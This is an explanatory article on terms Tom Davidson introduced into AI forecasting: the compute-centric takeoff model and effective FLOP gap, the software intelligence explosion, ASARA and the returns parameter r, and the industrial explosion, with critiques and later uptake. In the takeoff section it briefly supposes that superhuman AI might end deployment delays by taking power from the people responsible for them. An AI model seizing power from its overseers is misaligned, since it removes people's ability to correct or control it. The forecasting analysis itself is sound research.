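# Terms and frames Tom Davidson introduced into AI forecasting and strategy

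## Takeoff measured in computing power: the compute-centric framework and the effective FLOP gap

Tom Davidson studies risks from advanced AI at Forethought, a research organisation. He previously worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He also sits on the board of Epoch, a group that researches trends in AI. His recent work is mainly about how long AI will take to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, and whether a few people could use such AI to seize power. He coined some of the terms in his reports, while others are older ideas that he defined and quantified.

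"Takeoff", one of the older terms in AI forecasting, means the period in which AI goes from having a large economic effect to being able to do all cognitive work, though writers have put the start and the end in different places. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as the period from human-level AI to AI that far surpasses people. Interest in the subject goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too, and that its successors would be better still. Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast, accelerating AI progress that arises because AI improves AI.

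Good offered no way to calculate how fast this would happen. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, writing for Open Philanthropy, forecast when such AI would arrive based on the computation needed to train it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Cotra's forecast, known as Bio Anchors, uses comparisons with biology, chiefly the human brain, to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. It then projects better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets until somebody can afford the training run. The forecast leaves out Good's loop, even though AI that can do a fair part of a researcher's job ought to speed up the trends it extrapolates. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) added the loop.

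### Measuring the distance

The framework rests on a strong assumption: some quantity of computation, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. (AGI here is AI that could do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional.) Better algorithms merely lower the quantity. That lets Davidson fold algorithms and hardware into a single measure, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. If algorithms improve until one FLOP does what ten did in 2020, a training run of the same physical size has ten times the effective compute. For the world's largest training run,

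effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP.

Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

Davidson measures AI capability by the share of cognitive tasks it can do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that a person could do remotely, so even plumbing includes many of them. Davidson coined the term "effective FLOP gap" for how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all these tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), though he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

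In Davidson's framework, AI can do a task if it could "readily" perform it, meaning that an organisation would profit from making the necessary changes to its software and working habits, and could make them within a year if it gave them priority. A laboratory demonstration is not enough. *Automating* a task also requires enough computation to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace everyone who does the task now. If an AI matched every professional but the world had only enough computation to run a thousand copies, it would count as AGI but automate very little.

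Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, since a single success such as self-driving vehicles might reach it, and 50% too high, since by then AI might already have transformed the economy. He also roughly estimates the dollar value of the 20% mark. World output in 2023 was about $100 trillion, half of which went to labour, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion.

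Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude is a judgement based on limited and conflicting evidence. His median guess for training AGI was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he doubted that a run of 10^27 would produce AI able to do even a fifth of the work, which caps the gap at nine orders of magnitude. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which gives a gap of five. Human brains suggest a gap of only two. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average, so a tenfold increase would be worth some 120 points if one extrapolates "heroically", as Davidson puts it, and a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the training computation. But some tasks may require training on projects that last a month while others need only seconds,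 and this alone could create a gap of more than five.

### From distance to years

The length of takeoff is the effective FLOP gap divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson first calculated it for a world in which people keep building better AI but never use it. Once investors "wake up" to the technology's value, spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, the computation that a dollar buys doubles at first at about the same pace, and software efficiency doubles in a little over two years. For a while the largest training run can also grow by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. During that phase effective compute rises by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and afterwards by about 0.4. At an average of 0.5, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross.

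The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation at the centre of the report, uses the effective compute of the largest training run to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do at each time step. In the best-guess scenario, this share is 20% at 10^32 FLOP and 100% at 10^36. AI takes over that share of tasks in the general economy, chip research and software research. Output rises, chips and algorithms improve faster, and budgets grow, so the next time step begins with a larger training run.

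If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which by itself multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*). Copies of the AI will also soon outnumber the workers they replaced, which raises output further until the tasks that only people can do become a bottleneck. Davidson sets ρ, the parameter economists use to describe the strength of such a bottleneck, at −0.5, on evidence that he calls only weakly relevant. The largest possible multiplier is then 1/(1 − *x*)^3. Automating half of the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64, so most of the acceleration comes late. The full model includes other constraints that slow progress, such as the limited supply of computers for running experiments.

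With these best guesses, takeoff lasts about five years. Treating human investment more carefully lengthens the eight-year estimate to about twelve years, and including AI's help with research then shortens it to five.

Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible (a Monte Carlo analysis). The median fell to about three years. Part of the drop comes from excluding combinations of inputs that implied AI was already doing a noticeable share of the world's work in 2023, which shrinks the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The rest comes from the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work. He then adjusted the results by eye for what the model omits to get his own probabilities.

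| Percentile | Monte Carlo: years from 20% to 100% | Davidson's personal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

Both columns assume that full automation comes by 2100. The medians match, but Davidson's own range is much wider. He gave more weight to takeoffs of under a year, mainly because a sudden advance could carry AI across even a large gap. He lengthened the rest by around 30% to account for delays in deploying AI, moving people to new work and gathering data.

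Using the same estimates of what AGI takes to train, the model also put the median year for full automation at 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors did. Both this date and the length of takeoff depend heavily on the training requirement. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 10^31, the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years and full automation moved up to 2033. This input mattered most, followed by the effective FLOP gap, and nobody has measured either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the related criticism that the parameters Davidson added to Bio Anchors are as uncertain as Cotra's and dominate the output.

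### Gradual and still fast

All of these figures describe what AI could do if organisations set about using it. Davidson calls this capabilities takeoff and separates it from impact takeoff, the growth of AI's actual effect on the world. He expected impact takeoff to be slower because regulators, wary customers and ordinary caution delay deployment. He guessed that AI would take something like ten years to spread in practice from 20% of tasks to nearly all of them, provided that it does what people intend, compared with about three years for capabilities. These delays matter less inside an AI company that uses AI for its own research, so he expected the two speeds to stay close there. He also thought that AI well above human level might abruptly end the delays, either by speeding up its own deployment or by taking power from the people responsible for them, and that its impact would then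 grow very quickly.

The distinction between gradual and slow is probably the most durable part of the report, because a reader can accept it while doubting every number in the table above. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that AI progress would probably be continuous and concluded that takeoff would be slow. Davidson agrees that progress will probably be continuous, and gave a substantial jump around human level only about a 6% chance. But continuous progress can still be fast. The Full Takeoff Model has no jumps, yet a tenth of its simulated takeoffs last less than ten months.

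### What the model gets wrong or leaves out

The model's code gives an odd result if you assume that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson guessed but leave the estimate for the easiest 20% unchanged. The requirement for AGI rises from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven, while the 20% mark stays at 10^32. The milestones before 20% should not move, but they arrive earlier.

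A critic who read the code found the reason. The model derives the requirement for every level of automation from two inputs, the requirement for AGI and the gap. A wider gap stretches the whole curve, including the part below 20%. To find the requirement for 5% of tasks, the code divides the AGI requirement by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7. This gives about 10^30.6 FLOP with Davidson's inputs and 10^29.5 with the new ones, less than a tenth as much. Investors in the model wake up when AI can automate 6% of tasks, so making the hard tasks harder causes them to wake up about two and a half years sooner. Davidson replied that if tasks lie close together above the 20% mark, one should, other things equal, expect them to lie close together below it. That is a sensible default, but it is still an assumption about the world. When the critic tied the early milestones to the 20% mark instead,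 takeoff in this example lengthened from 8.6 years to 11.

The same critic disputed Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI comes sooner. Davidson had offered this conclusion even to people who reject the framework. It follows within the model because a wide gap means that AI good enough to help with research appears early. Outside the model, whatever widens the gap may change other things too. If practical obstacles make the later tasks hard to automate, they may also make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers. With inputs chosen to reflect this, the model can give both a slower takeoff and a later AGI. The critic seems right, since Davidson's rule describes what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

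The model leaves out data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise tasks. Davidson lists this as a limitation and says it could push the answer either way, depending on how quickly developers can get more of both. He suggests that a fuller theory might have a gap that either more computation or better data could cross. The omission is partly a matter of classification. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute that a given capability needs, "through better algorithms or data", so good data already counts as software under that definition. But the model makes software grow with spending on research, and the supply of good data may not grow the same way.

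A deeper worry is that the framework places every task on one scale of difficulty. AI has unusual strengths, such as speed, memory and tireless attention, and these may let it do a fifth of the world's cognitive work while it is still very bad at much of the rest. Davidson took this as a reason to expect a wide gap. He also conceded that his evidence for a narrow gap, the comparison of brain sizes, treats intelligence as a single quantity and so does not account for AI's uneven abilities.

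The value of an algorithm also depends on how much computation it has to work with, so software improvements do not convert into effective compute at the fixed rate that the equation needs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives figures from experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed about 6 times less computation than the older LSTM design for training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 28 times less at 10^17. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the value of algorithms depends on scale, but argues that companies probably measure their progress over intervals too short for the error to grow large.

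### Training compute as a guide in 2026

Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since raised a different difficulty for the framework. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies pace themselves with common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital (2026) reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong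 post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but the largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, since the claim covers only "most" models.

This is compatible with Davidson's equation, which includes algorithms, but it gives them more weight. He had made the deliberately conservative assumption that the efficiency of software for training AGI was doubling every two and a half years. At that pace, six years of progress would make a given amount of physical computation equivalent to about five times as much, so a model trained in 2026 with 10^26 FLOP would have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is more than five orders of magnitude short of the 10^32 at which takeoff begins in his best-guess scenario. Either the models of 2026 are that far from doing a fifth of cognitive work, or software has improved much faster than he assumed. Kaplan's account favours the second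 explanation, and Davidson noted that faster software progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

Kaplan's other evidence is harder to fit into the framework. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them and scores only 137. Reinforcement learning explains the difference. Davidson's definition can accommodate this, because he counts every algorithmic improvement as more effective compute. But forecasters must then infer effective compute from a model's abilities, which the measure was meant to predict, and they can learn little from counting FLOP about how far the world has moved across the effective FLOP gap.

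### Who took it up

Davidson begins his acknowledgements by thanking the researcher Carl Shulman for "introducing many of the core ideas". Epoch's staff wrote the code for the Full Takeoff Model and built a public version in which visitors can enter their own assumptions. Davidson sits on Epoch's board, so this work is better described as a collaboration than as outside adoption.

GovAI, an AI governance centre, hosted a talk on the model in March 2023, when the report was still a draft (*Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). The blogger Scott Alexander explained the model at length for general readers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had commented on the work before publication, later judged it the best model of takeoff in the world, though he thought it unfortunate that nobody had built a better one. Google DeepMind used the model in a 2025 paper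 on AGI safety.

The phrase "effective FLOP gap" has not been adopted as widely as the model. Its clearest later use is in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation with a parameter called the "FLOP gap fraction". This is Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% automation divided by the distance from the largest training run at the start of the simulation to AGI, both in orders of magnitude. The default value is 0.52. If AGI were eleven orders of magnitude away, the gap would be nearly six, wider than Davidson's best guess.

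Other recent work measures takeoff without reference to computation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) borrows its takeoff period from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that measures from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that this would take a year and a half if nobody slows down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* blurs Davidson's definition by crediting him with estimating the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. That is Bostrom's interval, which begins where Davidson's ends.

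## Software intelligence explosion and ASARA: AI that improves AI without new chips

Davidson's 2023 model combines feedback through software, chips and investment. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion usually argue that hardware would hold it back, since new chips take years to design and build. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether better software could sustain an explosion without new chips.

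They coined two terms. ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", is AI that can do every task in AI research and development, so it could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A software intelligence explosion happens if ASARA makes AI progress faster and faster by improving AI software on a fixed amount of hardware. "Software" covers everything except the hardware: network designs, training methods, data, prompts, and the surrounding programs ("scaffolding") that let a model use tools or work with copies of itself.

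Full automation matters because training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips used for training can then run a huge number of copies. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that number at hundreds of thousands for a leading model, and they expected millions within a few years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar figure with a different method. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Eth and Davidson guessed that such a workforce would cut the time in which software doubles in efficiency from about six months to one or two.

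That would be a large speed-up, but not yet an explosion. Progress could jump to a faster pace and then slow as the easy discoveries ran out.

### Three borderline cases

AI that does 95% of AI research is not ASARA, but it could still make research much faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same kind of bottleneck as Davidson's 2023 model, in which the tasks left to humans limit research output. At 95% automation, that limit is about 2,000 times what the human staff could produce alone, given Tadepalli's figure for how poorly one task substitutes for another. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

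If automation stopped at 95%, though, the ceiling would stay where it was and the acceleration would end. For the acceleration to continue, the human share has to keep shrinking. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even if that share approaches zero without ever reaching it, so ASARA is a convenient starting point for the analysis but not a necessary one.

The second case is AI that can do all of the research but costs too much to run. Eth and Davidson count this as ASARA. They imagine a first version that needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people. They expect the cost to fall soon afterwards. Later definitions exclude this case. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that ASARA can replace each human researcher with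 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labour by 900. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "R&D automatability" and requires AI to match human researchers at equal cost. A definition that includes cost is more useful for forecasting, because very expensive ASARA might change little when it arrives.

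In practice, Eth and Davidson expect the stock of chips to grow while progress accelerates. The fixed hardware in their definition is a thought experiment. Acceleration counts as a software intelligence explosion if it would still happen with the supply of chips frozen, even if new data centres are opening. If it depends on the new chips, it is another kind of intelligence explosion. Observers could not see what would have happened without the new chips, so they would have to estimate how much of the acceleration depended on them.

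### Similar names for different things

Davidson's 2023 report had already discussed the idea under the name "software-only singularity", as Eth and Davidson say in a footnote. The 2025 paper renamed the idea and argued for it more fully.

Shulman and Sandberg's term "software-limited singularity" refers to software delaying the start of an explosion, whereas Eth and Davidson's "software intelligence explosion" refers to software driving the explosion once it has begun. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responds to writers who expected cheap hardware to bring human-level AI within a couple of decades. It considers what would happen if software turned out to be the hard part. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one,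 because the longer the software takes, the more cheap computing power will be available when it arrives.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is older and much looser than "software intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues say the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it in the 2000s and may have invented it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed types of self-improving software and their limits. Some writers now apply the phrase to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to one that has fully automated the process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work, including cases where the gains soon die out. A software intelligence explosion is therefore one possible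 result of recursive self-improvement.

### The toy model and r

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to explain the difference between an explosion and a fizzle. The model starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Papers make AI more efficient, and each time efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, so it takes two months.

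Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, so the first takes 2, the second 6, and the third 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress keeps slowing because the number of papers needed grows faster than the workforce.

Now suppose the successive doublings need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, which take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, and AI becomes infinitely efficient. In reality some physical limit would stop this, but AI might improve enormously first.

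The dividing line is a doubling in the number of papers. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the returns to software R&D, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The fizzle above has an r of about 0.63 and the explosion about 1.7. At exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a steady rate.

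Software can still improve fast in a fizzle, where each doubling takes longer than the last. If software first doubles a month after ASARA arrives and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total improvement of about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The reasoning comes from growth economics, in particular a 1995 model by Charles Jones. In that model, λ describes how much extra progress comes from adding researchers who work at the same time, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson define r as λ/β. Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, the power to which the level of AI is raised in the growth equation. Both versions exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable. Davidson and Houlden's median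 assumptions give 1.2 under Eth and Davidson's definition and 1.05 under Ord's.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before ASARA exists by comparing the growth of human research effort with the resulting improvement in software. Epoch did this for computer vision, using the number of researchers to measure effort. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

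According to Chan and colleagues, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But in two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1.

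These figures also measure something slightly different from what the theory needs. They track how efficiently people can *train* a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently a company can *run* one. And they come from years in which researchers had more computing power to work with every year, which may have produced some of the gains credited to research effort. Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for such problems one at a time:

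| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the greater ability of models that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting | 4 |
| Stop the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

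The final figure is close to the measured one only because large guesses in opposite directions nearly cancel. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects this. They put the chance that r starts above 1 at about 60%.

### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden also estimated a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They gave about 20% to more than ten years of progress in one year, and thought thirty years in one would require a major change in how AI works.

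Their simulation has three main inputs: r, the immediate speed-up when a company deploys ASARA, and the distance to the limits of software. For the speed-up, they used a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, based partly on a survey of five researchers. For the limits, they compared a human lifetime of learning, which takes perhaps 10^24 FLOP, with training ASARA, which they assumed takes 10^28. They then guessed how far learning could improve on the brain, for instance with better data, and arrived at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. The simulation lowers r steadily as software approaches the limit, so every explosion eventually ends.

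The simulation also adds an exponent, p, to the formula for doubling times, making it 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The exponent accounts for researchers getting in each other's way and depending on computing power. With the median p of 0.3 and an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so the acceleration is much gentler than in the toy model.

Most of the compression in a typical run comes from the initial jump in the speed of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. A sixfold software speed-up would therefore fit three years of overall progress into one, with no further acceleration, and their distribution gives a 60% chance of an initial speed-up at least that large. Much of the headline forecast could therefore hold even if r does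 not exceed 1, but most of it would fail if ASARA only doubled the speed of software research.

### Experiments and training runs

The most serious objection is that experiments need computing power. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and with a fixed stock of chips, a million new researchers would have to share what a few thousand had before.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. A vast AI workforce could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and turn to methods that need little computation, such as prompting.

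Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), showed why reducing the compute each experiment needs may not be enough. Suppose an idea must be tested at close to the size of the best current models. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency halves the compute needed to repeat an earlier experiment, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model on the same chips, and a test at that new level takes as much compute as before. The number of useful experiments therefore stays fixed while the number of researchers grows rapidly. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they must. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how well labour can substitute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues,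 who include both of them, call that attempt inconclusive.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation makes the fairly favourable assumption that more labour can always make up for fixed computing power, though with diminishing returns. If research is closer to needing the two in fixed proportions, progress stalls however many AI researchers there are. Their low estimate of p reduces the effect of extra labour but does not allow for progress stalling completely.

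Retraining also causes delay, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can improve an existing model without starting again, and can use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. When Davidson and Houlden included retraining time in their simulation, they still found that three years of progress in one year was likely.

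Ord points out that the toy model reaches infinity at month 8 only because the time per doubling shrinks towards zero. If each cycle of improvement takes at least some minimum time, AI's growth rate can keep rising, say from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after, but AI cannot reach infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He sketches a path on which automation speeds up the cycles, progress settles into a fast but steady exponential, and then it levels off near some limit. His argument corrects the mathematics but gives little reason for calm, because Eth and Davidson never predicted infinite AI and a fast exponential could still make AI far more capable within a year.

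### More researchers or better ones

Ord's other criticism is that models of this kind describe an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of an AI, but the copies are no smarter. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

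The toy model is open to this criticism, but r is meant to include gains in ability. Eth and Davidson count an improvement as one doubling of software if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as running twice as many copies would. It is hard to determine how many extra copies a given gain in ability is worth. Davidson and Houlden estimated that doubling the effective compute used in training is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. They relied on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5.

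Tadepalli doubts that any such exchange rate exists. It would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model has one version of r for efficiency and another for capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, because extra copies cannot do tasks beyond their abilities, and a more capable AI with no gain in efficiency just spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

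Using recent trends, Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49% figure does not reflect Whitfill and Wu's objection.

Cunningham and colleagues add that the gains may be narrow. AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while improving much more slowly at other economically valuable work. That would count as a software intelligence explosion if broad ability did not matter, but it would affect the world less than the explosion Eth and Davidson have in mind.

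### The evidence in late 2026

AI was already speeding up AI research by the autumn of 2026. METR spent three months inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), METR found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI for research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

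This is strong evidence for the first half of Eth and Davidson's argument, that automation speeds up research. It is much weaker evidence for the second half, because Anthropic's computing power was not held constant and people were still doing much of the work. If AI short of ASARA has already doubled the pace, it will have used up some of the easy improvements, so the arrival of ASARA may make less difference than a comparison with 2024 suggests. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this problem, and a variant of their model with a gradual build-up gives broadly the same forecast.

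Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. They calculated that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they roughly estimated the actual increase at 9%. They also found signs that this figure was rising, so it may soon reach the threshold.

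### Who took it up

Economists have used r the most. Tadepalli builds directly on it. Cunningham and colleagues name Davidson's 2023 report as one of two founding works in their field, and they also build on a 2026 paper that Davidson wrote with three economists, including their co-author Basil Halperin.

Some of the influence between Davidson's work and *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, ran from the scenario to Davidson. The scenario's takeoff forecast relied less on r than on estimates of how long people would need to build superhuman AI without help. Davidson and Houlden used the forecast's interviews with researchers to estimate the speed-up from ASARA, and gave about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the forecast's median scenario. Tadepalli places a later 2025 model from the AI Futures Project in the same family as Eth and Davidson's, but the similarity may only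 mean that both started from Jones's work.

The most prominent paper on the subject is by Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They cite Eth and Davidson for the central idea and use r to weigh the evidence. Davidson and Eth are also coauthors, so the paper shows that the argument has gained influential supporters, but not that others took it up independently.

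The terms have changed since. Chan and colleagues and Tadepalli both write "software-driven intelligence explosion", and Chan and colleagues say "full automation" where Eth and Davidson would have said ASARA. "Recursive self-improvement" now seems to be the more common term for the process. Ord adopts it to follow "the recent literature", and it appears in the titles of Cunningham and colleagues' paper and a June 2026 Anthropic report on the company's progress towards automating AI development. But Cunningham and colleagues found the phrase too ambiguous for their analysis and replaced it with "self-sustaining acceleration". Their definition is nearly the same as Eth and Davidson's, that AI alone can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power.

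## Industrial explosion: robots and factories that build more of themselves

In an industrial explosion, physical production grows at an accelerating rate as automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots. A software intelligence explosion, by contrast, could leave the world's mines, power stations and factories unchanged. Davidson and his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar set out how an industrial explosion might happen, and how fast, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note.

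Today a company can build a second factory but cannot manufacture the people to staff it, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If robots could do all the work, including making robots, then doubling the robots and factories would roughly double output, and the owners could use that output to double them again. Production would grow exponentially even if technology did not improve. If technology did improve, each doubling would take less time than the last. By contrast, when r is below 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the one before.

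An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double and grows by about a third in ten years. An economy that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold over the same ten years.

Besides the software intelligence explosion, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) describes an "AI-technology" explosion, in which AI also designs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also expands chip production. All three concern how capable AI becomes, while an industrial explosion concerns how much the economy can physically make. The full-stack explosion overlaps with an industrial explosion because making far more chips takes more factories and electricity. But an industrial explosion could happen even if AI stopped getting smarter once it could run the robots.

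### Who used the phrase first

The phrase "industrial explosion" is older than Davidson and Hadshar's note, though their wording, "what we're going to call an 'industrial explosion'", reads like a coinage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which Axios covered in June 2024. He meant the same thing by it, robot factories producing more robot factories, and also described AI first directing human workers and then replacing them with robots. The chapter cites Davidson and Carl Shulman on the returns to AI research, but not for this term. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also used the phrase as a section title in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, two months before Davidson and Hadshar's note.

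The idea had circulated under other names. In June 2023, Carl Shulman discussed "robot doublings" on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*), including how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. In 2024, he described a machine economy that copies all its components every few months, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. The economist Robin Hanson uses a similar name for a similar idea in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Davidson therefore helped define and quantify the industrial explosion but did not name it.

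### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar assume plentiful AI that thinks as well as top human experts. They divide what follows into three stages, though they accept that one might be skipped.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following AI instructions | A one-time rise in output of about 10 times |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster |
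| Nanotechnology | Machines built at a very small scale | Doubling eventually in days or weeks |

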